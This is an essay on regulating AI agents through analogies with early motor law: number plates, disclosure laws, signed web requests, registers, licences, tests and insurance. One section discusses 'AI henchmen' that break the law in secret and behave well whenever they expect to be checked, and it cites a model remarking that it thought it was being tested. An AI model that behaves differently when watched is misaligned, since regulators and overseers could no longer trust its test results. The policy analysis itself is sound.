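A combined cap on all the machines one owner runs works only if officials can tell which machines belong to that owner. Parliament had a similar problem with speed limits, because a constable who timed a car correctly still had to find out who owned it. It responded in 1903 by requiring cars to carry number plates.

### From the owner's name to the number plate

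Before the Locomotive Act of 1861, British owners already had to paint their names on their carts and wagons. The Act required the owner's name on every engine too, and the Act of 1865 added the owner's place of residence. A name was enough for a machine that moved at walking pace and seldom left its district, because anyone it harmed could walk beside it and read the name.

A passer-by has much less time to read a name on a fast car than on a slow one. Paris began requiring a number as well as the owner's name and address in 1893. New York's 1901 law used the owner's initials, which were short but not unique. The state registered 954 vehicles in the first year. Even if all 17,576 combinations of three initials had been equally common, about 26 pairs of owners would have shared initials. New York replaced the initials with numbers in 1903.

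Britain's Motor Car Act of the same year used four connected rules to make cars and their drivers identifiable. Each council gave a separate number to every car it registered, and the mark on the car showed both the number and the council, so no two cars had the same mark. The council kept a register of these cars. If a driver committed an offence and refused to give his name, the owner had to provide any information that might identify him. It was also an offence to drive a car without a mark, or with one that was hard to read.

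Without the last rule, a driver who meant to speed could have taken off the plate. A constable who saw someone driving dangerously in a car with no number plate could arrest the driver without a warrant. After an accident, a driver had to stop and, if asked, give his own name and address, the owner's name and address, and the car's number. Registration cost £1 for a car and 5 shillings for a motorcycle. Makers and dealers could pay up to £3 a year for a general mark to use on any car they were testing or showing to a buyer.

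### The Automobile Club and the price of identification

Motorists at first hated the idea of number plates. According to Autocar's *Controversy over introduction of numberplates*, the magazine asked in 1900 why drivers alone should have to bear "the mark of Cain". In 1901 the Automobile Club, the leading motorists' organisation, sent county councils a manifesto that 99 percent of its members had signed. In it, the club argued that numbers would make the public think a car owner was "likely to misconduct himself", and that this stigma would stop gentlemen from buying cars.

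A year later the club reversed its position, saying that motorists had to either accept identification or keep the 12 mph limit. The club then promoted a bill, which John Scott-Montagu, MP for the New Forest, introduced in the Commons. Hansard (1902) describes the bill as providing for a conspicuous number on each car and licences for drivers. The minister responsible saw no chance of it progressing that session. According to Hansard (1902), another MP asked him a week later to require registration and remove the fixed speed limit together, but the minister gave no pledge.

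The county council of Haddington, in Scotland, had already proposed much the same exchange in 1899. It resolved that drivers should choose their own speed on a clear road, provided that every car carried a large number, lit at night. When the Earl of Wemyss brought this resolution to the House of Lords in May 1903, the Secretary for Scotland, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, largely agreed, saying that distinguishing marks would justify "a very much more liberal allowance" on speed (Hansard, 1903).

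The club's leaders therefore accepted identification in exchange for higher speeds, but many motorists did not. Scott-Montagu told the Commons in August that, judging by his letters, motorists opposed the government's bill, and that supporting it had earned him "a good deal of odium" from them, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1903). MPs also insisted on a speed limit, so the final Act combined compulsory plates with a limit of 20 mph and gave motorists only part of what the club had hoped to gain.

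### Objections and enforcement

Several of Autocar's readers objected to number plates. One did not want his private carriage "disfigured by a placard proper to a cab". Another expected practical jokers and nervous people to report his number without cause. Mr G. de Freville proposed that only inconsiderate drivers should carry numbers, to warn the public about them. Under his scheme, police could not have traced anyone's first offence. Chief constables, most of whom favoured numbers, replied that constables and steam launches already carried them.

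The best evidence for plates came from Hampshire. Over the Easter holidays of 1903, its chief constable received thirty or forty complaints that cars had done serious damage, and the police could identify the drivers in only three or four cases. In Scotland, Balfour had many complaints about people who hired cars and drove in districts where nobody knew them.

One MP argued that the old speed limit had failed for lack of identification, and that with plates any private person who saw a speeding car could take the owner to court. Another wanted good identification and moderate penalties instead of the bill's "savage" ones. Better identification can indeed deter as much as a heavier fine. If police identify one offender in ten, a £10 fine costs an offender £1 on average, and if they identify half, it costs £5.

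Hampshire's figures cover one county over one holiday, and there is no matching count from after 1904, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Plates did not stop all drivers from fleeing. In the United States, where every car has had one for a century, hit-and-run crashes killed about 2,000 people in 2016. Registration also gave governments a count of vehicles, which they needed to calculate deaths per vehicle.

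Peers debated whether to excuse drivers whose numbers were hidden by dust or mud. The Earl of Rosslyn wanted to, but Balfour refused, saying that "dust and mud are the very things I want to provide against", according to Hansard (1903). He had heard of drivers who greased their lamps so that dirt would stick. The final Act, however, excused a driver who had taken all reasonably practicable steps to keep the mark clear.

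The Earl of Dartmouth proposed that councils refuse to register any car that could exceed 30 mph on the flat. Balfour sympathised, but said that about 55 percent of the cars in use would fail this test and that an owner could evade it in a few moments by changing the gearing. Dartmouth withdrew the proposal, and councils registered cars without assessing them.

### Three aims of identification

The number plate was mainly used to trace people after an offence or accident. Proposals for AI agents also use identification for two other purposes, and each purpose requires a different kind of mark.

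| Aim | What the mark has to show | When someone needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people | That a machine is acting | At the start of the encounter |
| Finding who is responsible | A unique number that leads to a named owner | Usually after harm |
| Letting others refuse entry | The kind of agent or the company behind it, in a form software can check | Before each visit |

Scott Shambaugh's case shows that people can recognize an agent as a machine without being able to identify its operator. He knew the agent that attacked him was a machine because its website described it as an AI agent, but he could not find out who ran it. The operator eventually contacted him anonymously.

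### Walsh's Turing Red Flag law

Walsh was mainly concerned with warning people. He named his proposal after Alan Turing, the computing pioneer who proposed a test of whether a machine can pass for a person. The first part of the law would require designers to make autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else. The second would make each system identify itself "at the start of any interaction with another agent". Walsh deliberately included other machines as agents, such as the car-buying bot he imagined. As a precedent for the first part, he cites a 2004 California law requiring toy guns to be clear or brightly coloured in public so that police do not mistake them for real ones.

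Walsh gives four examples:

- **Driverless cars** could carry a special plate, like a learner driver's, or a flashing magenta light. They would also broadcast their position and speed to nearby vehicles, with safeguards for the privacy of the people inside.
- **Virtual assistants** would have to admit what they are. When Walsh asked Apple's Siri whether it was a computer, a human or an AI, it dodged all three questions. He worried most about young children and people with dementia.
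- **Online poker** sites mostly ban bots already. Walsh suspected that most players would want to know if an opponent was one, since a bot never tires and calculates odds very accurately.
- **Computer-generated text** is the example he was least sure about. The Associated Press was already using a program to write most of its reports on American company earnings. Walsh thought readers might accept unlabelled weather maps and tables of share prices but want a label on match reports.

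The case for marking driverless cars is weaker than it looks because three of Walsh's examples rely on the cars driving well. He says other drivers could assume that a driverless car will stop at a changing traffic light, see through fog with its radar and wait its turn at a junction. Waymo's school bus violations in Austin show that driverless cars sometimes drive badly, and a driver who trusted the mark could then be in more danger than one who never saw it. Walsh's fourth example, that the car may slow down at a diversion, is a better argument for a mark because it gives other drivers a reason to take care.

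Walsh concedes that a machine that passes for human might make better interactive fiction, or a better companion for an elderly person. He also thinks society might later repeal the law.

 

Self-driving cars may no longer need a marker once people are used to them, much as horses got used to engines. Familiarity helps less on the telephone or in an email, where even someone who deals with AI every day may be unable to tell a good imitation from a person. A drafter could therefore put an expiry date on the marker rule for cars but not on the rule that AI must identify itself in conversation.

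### Disclosure laws since 2019

Legislatures have since enacted parts of Walsh's proposal, mostly for chatbots.

| Law | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote |
| Utah's AI law | May 2024, amended in 2025 | A business must admit to using AI if a customer clearly asks; licensed professions must say so first in high-risk conversations |
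| Maine's chatbot law | 2025 | A business must disclose a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could take for a person |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | An AI companion must tell users that it is not human, and repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one |

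The European duty is the broadest. Since 2 August 2026, it has required AI systems that interact directly with people to be identified as AI no later than the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

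California's law is much narrower because a prosecutor has to prove an intent to mislead. Article 50 doesn't require this proof, but it protects only human beings, so an agent doesn't have to identify itself to a dealer's bot. An agent that buys something through an ordinary web form may not interact directly with any person either. All five laws require only a warning, so a company can comply by saying that a machine is speaking, without giving the user a number that can be traced to the machine's owner.

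### Signed web requests

Web browsers already identify themselves with a "user-agent string", a line of text sent with every request for a page. But a program can put any text in this string, so an agent can send the same one as an ordinary browser, and an impostor can copy that of a well-known agent.

Cryptographic signatures make copying much harder. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, proposed a method called Web Bot Auth, which works as follows:

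1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, it uses the secret key to sign the request. The signature covers the address of the site and an expiry time.
3. The site looks up the published key and checks that it matches the signature.
4. The site decides whether to admit the agent, limit what it can do or refuse it.

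A thief who copies the signature cannot use it on another site or after it expires. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. But a valid signature identifies only the company that holds the key. It does not show which customer sent the agent or whether the agent will behave well.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed a more detailed identifier for each running copy of a system, which could link to information such as its record of past incidents. This would help a seller decide whether to trust an agent, but someone would have to keep the record accurate.

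American standards work is at an early stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on AI agents and published a concept paper on their identity and authorisation. The paper deals mainly with agents inside organisations, which need to know what files each agent may open. This is easier than identifying a stranger's agent in public, because the organisation controls both the agent and the files.

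### Registers of agents and their owners

A signature that identifies a company is useful only if someone can find and sue that company. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a public register of agents for this purpose. Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, compares it with the registration of corporations. Someone can sue a corporation without tracking down its shareholders because the state's records show its address and who accepts legal papers for it. The register would similarly link each agent to a person or business responsible for it.

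The register could work whether the law held the user or the developer liable. Hadfield also thinks legislatures may eventually let agents own property and be sued in their own names. Legislatures would then need a register even more, to record each agent's assets and obligations.

Enforcement would depend on the people and businesses that deal with agents. They would have to check an agent's registration or face a penalty, as employers must check that a new worker may legally work. An agent that broke the rules could lose its registration. Nobody could then lawfully deal with it, which is why Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". The checks would have to be frequent, because a seller who checked an agent last month would not know if it had since lost its registration.

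Companies could run registers themselves, but Hadfield argues that a private register can manage only the relations between its members and the parties to a transaction. A payment company's list of approved agents might help a shop recover money, but it would not have helped Shambaugh, who had not bought or sold anything.

His case is also difficult for Hadfield's scheme. An agent that publishes an insult has no buyer or seller to check its registration, so the website hosting the post would have to check it. Any register is also harder to maintain because software is so easy to copy that one owner can start thousands of agents in a day.

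Hadfield proposes a separate register for the most advanced AI models. Developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, training data, tests and known risks, but would not have to meet any standard. Officials would learn what models exist before deciding what to forbid, as they did with cars when councils registered them in 1904.

### Marker lamps on driverless cars

Driverless cars already have number plates, so a marker lamp only adds a warning that the car is driving itself. SAE International has recommended turquoise, a colour that other vehicle lights do not use. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had given it permission to fit turquoise lamps that come on when its automated system is driving. Police can also see from the lamps why a person behind the wheel is watching a film.

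The public seems to want such marks more than specialists do. In a British survey led by Jack Stilgoe of University College London, 87 percent of the public agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself, compared with 44 percent of experts. One worry is that people will take advantage of marked cars, for example by cutting in front of them because they expect them to brake. A city could test this by fitting lamps to half of a fleet and comparing how often other drivers cut in front of each half.

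### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is mainly about whether Amazon can keep Perplexity's AI shopping assistant out of its store. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the browser's shopping assistant, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

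Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out while the case continued. The judge thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even when customers had let the assistant into their own accounts, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

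The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order on 4 August. It held that the customer had accessed Amazon with the help of Perplexity's agent. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the agent could not be the intruder because the statute applies to persons, and an agent is not a person. The court found almost no earlier cases on who is responsible for an AI agent. Judge Milan Smith added that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep the agent out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

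Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reports that the judges limited their ruling to the evidence before them and set no general principles for AI agents. They decided who had entered Amazon's computers, not whether an agent must identify itself. A legislature that wants agents to identify themselves will need to pass a law requiring it.

The ruling also does not require Amazon to serve Perplexity's assistant. Amazon may still try to block it by technical means, which is much easier if the assistant identifies itself. Perplexity therefore has a commercial reason to keep its agent looking like an ordinary browser, at least until it gets something in return for identifying the agent.

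### Forgery, privacy and exclusion

**Forgery.** The 1903 Act made it an offence to forge a mark or lend one fraudulently. The County Councils Association had suggested a clause against such fraud, though Balfour thought the offence would be rare (Hansard, 1903). Cryptographic signatures are harder to forge than metal plates, but a thief can steal a secret key, and an owner can register under a false name.

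A missing identifier is a bigger problem than a forged one. Any constable could see that a car had no plate, but an agent without an identifier looks like a person using a browser. Making people prove that they are human puts the burden on the wrong party, like requiring pedestrians to wear numbers instead of cars. A more modest rule would require agents to identify themselves only for actions that already involve checks, such as making payments or opening an account. Agents without identifiers could still read public pages, where they do less harm.

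**Privacy.** A number plate originally revealed little about a car's owner, because a stranger needed the register to match the number to a name. Plates now protect privacy less. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator obtained her address from California's motor vehicle records, and in 1994 Congress restricted access to such records. British police cameras now read tens of millions of plates a day, so plates meant to be read by occasional witnesses can also be used to record where people travel.

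Software would read an agent's identifier from the first day, and shops could use it to link a customer's purchases across sites. To prevent this, an agent could show each site a different number, while the company that runs it kept the customer's name and released it only under a court order. But no single site could then tell how many agents belonged to one owner, so a regulator who wanted to enforce a cap on all of an owner's agents would need access to the company's records.

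**Exclusion.** The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. Identification could give websites power over rivals like that of turnpike trustees over steam carriages. Small developers might be shut out even without hostility, because a site may admit only the few signatures it recognises.

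One remedy might be a bargain like that of 1902, when motorists accepted number plates in the hope of driving faster. A council could not refuse to register a car because it disliked the maker. A law could similarly give registered agents a right to enter sites open to the public, while letting a site refuse them for published reasons such as fraud or excessive traffic. Amazon could reasonably object that its shop, unlike a road, is private property. A legislature might therefore limit the right to very large sites, or to agents using a customer's own account, since the customer already has permission to enter.

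## Licensing operators and requiring insurance

The Motor Car Act 1903 required number plates, which helped the police find dangerous drivers. It also created a driving licence, which a court could suspend to keep such drivers off the road. Later laws added a driving test and compulsory insurance. Licences, tests and insurance all have counterparts for AI agents, although it is often unclear who counts as an agent's driver.

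### Britain's licence of 1903

The five-shilling licence lasted a year, according to UK Parliament's text of the Act. The council did not ask whether the applicant had ever driven. People aged 14 to 16 could get a licence for motorcycles only. Drivers had to show their licences to any constable who asked, and employing an unlicensed driver was an offence.

The Act let courts use the licence to penalise drivers as well as identify them, though the British government's *History of road safety, The Highway Code and the driving test* describes it as "purely" a means of identification. After any driving offence except a first or second offence of speeding alone, a court could suspend the licence for as long as it chose. The court also had to write the conviction on the licence, so magistrates in another county could see the driver's record. A suspended driver could appeal, and the court could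 let him keep driving in the meantime.

The UK Parliament's Road Traffic Act 1930 still required no test from most applicants for a driving licence. They had to declare any disease or disability that would make their driving dangerous. A council had to refuse a licence to anyone who declared one, though many of them could then ask to take a test.

The 1930 Act also made bans more flexible. A court could ban a driver from only one class of vehicle. After six months he could ask the court to lift the ban, and after three years without a new endorsement he could get a clean licence. Driving while banned could bring up to six months in prison.

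### The driving test of 1935

The Road Traffic Act 1934 introduced a general driving test, which motoring organisations fought vigorously. According to *Introduction L test*, Oliver Stanley, the transport minister, thought the test's real value lay in the period before it, when learners would have to display L plates and drive only with a qualified driver beside them.

The driving test became compulsory on 1 June 1935 for everyone who had started driving since 1 April 1934. To avoid a rush, the government had offered it as a voluntary test from March. About 246,000 people applied and 63 percent passed. The 250 examiners each carried out between 9 and 16 half-hour tests a day. If each examiner did 12, they could test 3,000 people a day, so testing all the applicants would take about 82 days.

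The Press and Journal's *UK driving test celebrates 80th birthday* (2015) reports that annual deaths had fallen by 1,000 within a year of the test's introduction. The fall in official figures for 1935 was smaller, and much of it came before the test was compulsory.

The test also reached too few people to have had such a large effect so soon. About 155,000 people passed, while Britain had up to three million drivers, nearly all of them untested. A better comparison might come from the Second World War, when the government suspended testing. In 1947 it let people exchange wartime provisional licences for full ones without a test. Researchers could compare the later accidents of these drivers with those of drivers who had passed.

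### American licences and examinations

American states often required a licence long before they examined applicants, according to the federal table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997).

| State | First licence law | First examination | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 1903 | 1920 | 17 |
| Missouri | 1903 | 1952 | 49 |
| New Hampshire | 1905 | 1912 | 7 |
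| Connecticut | 1907 | 1914 | 7 |
| Maryland | 1910 | 1910 | 0 |
| California | 1913 | 1927 | 14 |
| New York | 1924 | 1924 | 0 |
| Illinois | 1939 | 1953 | 14 |

All states have required licences since 1954 and examinations since 1959, according to FHWA's *Highway Statistics 2004*.

Massachusetts rejected 21 percent of applicants in the year to December 1923, according to The Spectator (1925), but most people who failed the examination could try again. Baker wrote in *Protecting Our Highways by Licensing Our Drivers* (1933) that the state had at times failed as many as a quarter of applicants at the first attempt but ultimately refused 3 percent or fewer.

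### Whether licences and tests reduced deaths

Baker, an engineer at the National Safety Council, reported an early comparison of road deaths between 1916 and 1931 in states that had introduced licences with an examination and states that had no such law. Deaths in the examination states were 20 percent lower in 1926, and 31 percent lower in 1931, than they would have been if they had grown as fast as in the other states.

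The comparison did not divide deaths by vehicles or miles driven, so differences in traffic growth could explain the result. If traffic doubled in the examination states and tripled elsewhere, and deaths rose in proportion, the method would show a 33 percent benefit even though the examinations had achieved nothing. Baker noted that petrol use had recently grown faster in heavily urban states, several of which had examinations, but the data covered only 1931.

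Baker also argued that licences do nothing if a state issues them without an examination and rarely suspends them. He used Massachusetts as his model because it suspended or revoked more licences each year than it had fatal and injury accidents. But he gave no separate death rates for states that licensed drivers without examining them.

Modern studies have found little benefit from the tests themselves. In *Driver License Testing of Young Novice Drivers*, Haire, Williams and colleagues (2011) compared fatal crashes in American states with harder and easier tests. After accounting for older drivers' crashes and special restrictions on new drivers, they found no evidence that the tests affected fatal crashes. However, nearly all the tests were easy, so the study could not show the effect of a demanding one. They also cite an international review that estimated the effect of written tests on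 accidents at exactly zero. They thought harder tests could still help by delaying licences, because new drivers face the most danger in their first few months.

Some governments in Mexico did the opposite and abolished driving tests to stop bribery at test centres. *The Social Costs of Deregulation in a Fight Against Corruption* (Grabiszewski and Horenstein, 2024) found that Mexico City's roads seemed, if anything, to become safer. But *Drivers license requirements and road safety* (Cervantes, 2012), which covered the country's 87 largest urban areas between 1997 and 2008, found that abolishing both the written and driving tests was associated with about three times as many fatal accidents per head among people aged 15 to 19.

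The second result is probably too large. Cervantes also estimated 25 extra fatal accidents a year per 100,000 people of all ages, but Mexico's entire road death rate was 21.7 per 100,000. The Mexico City result has a different limitation. People could pass the test with a bribe, so it may never have kept many bad drivers off the road.

Licensing may improve drivers' accountability more than their skill, since a driver with a licence has less reason to run from the police. In 2015 California began issuing licences to immigrants without legal status. Hans Lueders, Jens Hainmueller and Duncan Lawrence (2017) found that hit-and-run accidents fell by 7 to 10 percent, while the total number of accidents did not change. *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?* covers fatal crashes across the United States and likewise found fewer drivers fleeing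 but no change in the fatality rate.

### Liability for early motor accidents

A victim could sue a motorist even where no motor law existed. In August 1901 a car owned by the Dunlop tyre company met horses crossing a road in Melbourne, and a colt bolted into it and broke a leg. Clapton (2004), in *Keeping Order*, writes that the chief justice of Victoria, who knew little about cars, asked for a demonstration outside the court. Dunlop's managers hoped the car's brakes and steering would impress him, but he concluded that the driver could have stopped at any moment and should have done so. He awarded the colt's owner £250. A company that could halt its AI agents instantly but lets them keep doing harm might lose a lawsuit for the same reason.

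The outcome of the Melbourne case depended on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Victims often find negligence hard to prove. In 1909, in *Wing v London General Omnibus Company*, the English Court of Appeal refused to hold a bus company liable for a skid without proof of negligence.

Germany chose a different rule in May 1909. Its motor vehicle law made the keeper of a car, meaning the person who ran it for his own use, liable for injuries it caused even if nobody had been careless. The keeper could escape liability only by showing that the accident was unavoidable and did not come from a fault in the car, so he was liable for injuries caused by a failed brake. The driver was also liable unless he could show that he had not been at fault.

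In return, the law capped what the keeper owed at 50,000 marks for one person killed or injured and 150,000 for several in the same accident. A victim who wanted more had to prove negligence. The law also did not cover people riding in the car, who had chosen to be there, or accidents caused by goods vehicles that could not exceed 20 km/h. The German rule made it easier for bystanders to win compensation, but there is little evidence on whether it made motorists more careful.

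### Compulsory insurance in Massachusetts and Britain

An injured person who wins a lawsuit gains little if the motorist cannot pay. To address this, Connecticut began in 1926 to let officials demand proof that a driver could pay for future accidents. They could demand it only after a serious accident or conviction, so the first victim could still go without compensation.

On 1 January 1927, Massachusetts became the first state to require owners to show a certificate of insurance before they could register a car. The policy had to cover at least $5,000 per person injured or killed and $10,000 per accident, but did not have to cover property damage. No other state followed until New York in the 1950s.

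In 1932 a committee based at Columbia University reported on several thousand accidents in different parts of the country. It found that victims usually received some payment when the motorist was insured, but only about a quarter or fewer did when he was uninsured. Many payments in serious cases still fell short of the victim's losses.

From the start of 1931, Britain required motorists to carry insurance against death or injury to third parties. A motorist could instead deposit £15,000 with the court authorities, which suited large companies. Anyone who drove uninsured risked a fine or prison and normally lost his licence for a year.

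British victims could still go uncompensated. An insurer could refuse to pay if its customer had broken a condition of the policy, such as a requirement to keep the car in good repair. Parliament restricted such refusals in 1934. In *Monk v Warbey* (1935), the Court of Appeal held that an owner who had lent his car to an uninsured driver had to compensate the victim himself. From 1946, insurers jointly funded the Motor Insurers' Bureau to pay people injured by uninsured drivers. A similar fund could help victims of an AI agent whose owner is uninsured or cannot be found.

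The effect on accidents is much less certain. British deaths per vehicle barely changed in 1931, but Parliament had removed the speed limit for private cars at about the same time. In Massachusetts, claims rose and insurers complained of fraud, but that does not prove accidents rose, because more victims now had someone to claim from.

Insurance could make drivers less careful, since the insurer pays for the damage they cause. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied all American states between 1970 and 1998, when many adopted compulsory insurance. They concluded that wider insurance coverage increased traffic deaths. They also estimated that no-fault laws, which limit a victim's right to sue, increased deaths by about 10 percent. Compulsory insurance is therefore easier to justify as a way to compensate victims than as a way to prevent accidents.

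### Who counts as an AI agent's driver

In 1865 an MP complained that he could not tell from the locomotives bill "who would be responsible for anything", according to Hansard. Police in San Bruno, California, had a similar problem in September 2025, when they stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law has let police send the company a notice of the violation.

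For a software agent there are four candidates.

| Candidate | Reason to hold it responsible | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who gives the agent its task | Chooses the goal and gains from the result | May never see the actions that cause harm |
| The deployer, which offers the agent to users | Sets its powers and spending limits, and can monitor it | May not be able to inspect or correct the model |
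| The developer, which trains the model | Can correct a fault in every copy | Cannot foresee every use |
| The model | Chose the action | Owns nothing with which to pay damages |

Courts and legislatures have so far rejected the last option. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about discounted fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the system caused the harm autonomously.

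More than one party can be responsible for the same accident. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned two thirds of the blame for a fatal crash to a Tesla driver and one third to Tesla. The driver had been using the company's driver assistance system while he looked for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses. For example, a private seller could not use it to recover money lost because a shopping agent tricked them into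 accepting a low price. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability, which would have helped victims prove fault under national laws.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

For cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's responsibilities among several parties. A company that wants a vehicle authorised as self-driving must take responsibility for how it drives. A business that runs vehicles with nobody in charge aboard needs an operator licence. Other self-driving vehicles have a "user-in-charge", who must be fit to drive but is not guilty of a driving offence if the car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. The user-in-charge must take over when the car gives enough warning and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

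The Act requires ministers to write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall.

The government can fine a company whose vehicles break the rules, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the vehicles' authorisation. Companies and their managers can also be prosecuted for hiding safety information or giving false information. A 2018 Act requires the insurer of a self-driving car to pay the victim before the parties settle who was to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The government planned to have the 2024 Act fully in force in the second half of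 2027.

A law on software agents could divide responsibility in much the same way. The developer would answer for faults in the model, the deployer for the agent's powers and monitoring, and the user for unlawful instructions. The safety standard would be harder to copy. A driving examiner can say what a careful and competent driver does at a junction, but there is no agreed standard for how an agent should bargain with strangers.

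### Testing and certifying agents

Agents could be tested on whether they obey the law. *Law-Following AI* proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and require companies to design agents that refuse illegal instructions. The proposal concerns future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. Anyone who wanted to deploy an agent for an especially dangerous use, above all in government, would first have to show that it follows the law.

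*Law-Following AI* contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so helps the people they serve. An effective henchman would often obey the law, as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit so that police do not stop him. Holding the owner liable would discourage a henchman from causing harm that victims could easily trace, but not from breaking the law in secret. Liability is also a weak deterrent in government, where officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. The article leaves open which laws agents should follow and whether they may sometimes take a legal risk.

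The henchman is also the hardest kind of agent to catch with a test, because it would behave well whenever it expected someone to check. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Learner drivers also take more care beside an examiner, but the examiner can be fairly sure that a learner who parks well has learned to park. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about an agent that can tell the test from real use. A regulator could reduce this problem by also checking a random sample of the agent's real work.

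Private certification has already begun. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for agents. Auditors check a company's safeguards and test how its agent responds to attempts to make it misbehave. In California, a 2025 bill, S.B. 813, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year.

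Certification can fail if the examiner gains by passing people. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2007) followed 822 applicants for driving licences in Delhi. Most of those who obtained one never took the official driving test, often because they had paid a go-between, and many then failed an independent test. An AI company that chooses and pays its own certifier could similarly look for a lenient one. A legislature could have the regulator assign certifiers or retest some certified agents.

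### Insurance for agents

Companies can already buy insurance for AI agents, though the market is small. AIUC offers cover only after a company's agent passes the tests in AIUC's standard. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Ordinary business insurance may become less useful, because since January 2026 the standard policy wording used by many American insurers has included optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

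The case for compulsory insurance is strongest for small companies. Suppose a company has $50,000 and its agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss to strangers. A safeguard that costs $3,000 a year would halve the risk.

| | Expected yearly cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| To the uninsured company | $500 | $250 | $250 |
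| To the insured company, as its premium | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The uninsured company has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, because the most it can lose is $50,000. A fully insured company saves more than the safeguard costs if the insurer can check it and lower the premium. If the insurer charges every company the same premium, the company loses that incentive.

Insurers of agents also face the risk of many claims at once, which motor insurers mostly did not. Car accidents are largely independent, so an insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $1,000 claim, pays close to $100,000 every year. If all 10,000 run agents on the same model, there might instead be a 1 percent annual chance of a fault that affects all of them. The average cost would be the same, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 million in a bad one. A law that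 required insurance might therefore need a cap like Germany's, with the developer or a public fund paying for losses above it.

### The American release arrangement of 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) therefore argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

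Unlike a driving licence, which applies to a person who uses a machine, this arrangement applies to a model before release. A government that approves a model has not checked who will deploy it, what powers they will give it or whether they will monitor it. Withdrawing the model also affects every customer, including those who used it safely, just as banning a make of car because of one reckless motorist would affect everyone who drove that make.

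The closer precedent is the Home Secretary's 1861 power to prohibit a type of engine, and even that power had published legal grounds. Under the 1903 Act, a motorist knew which offences could lead to the loss of his licence, had a hearing in court and could appeal. In early November 2026, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). An AI company that does not know the standard cannot prepare to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally.

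### Testing before use and withdrawal after misconduct

Britain relied on suspending bad drivers for more than thirty years before it began testing new ones. For agents, whether testing or suspension works better depends partly on how often a fault appears. Suppose all copies of an agent together perform a million tasks a day. A regulator can either test the agent on 10,000 realistic tasks before release or withdraw it 14 days after release if it causes harm.

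| The fault occurs once in | Chance that the test finds it | Cases of harm before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | Almost 100 percent | 14,000 |
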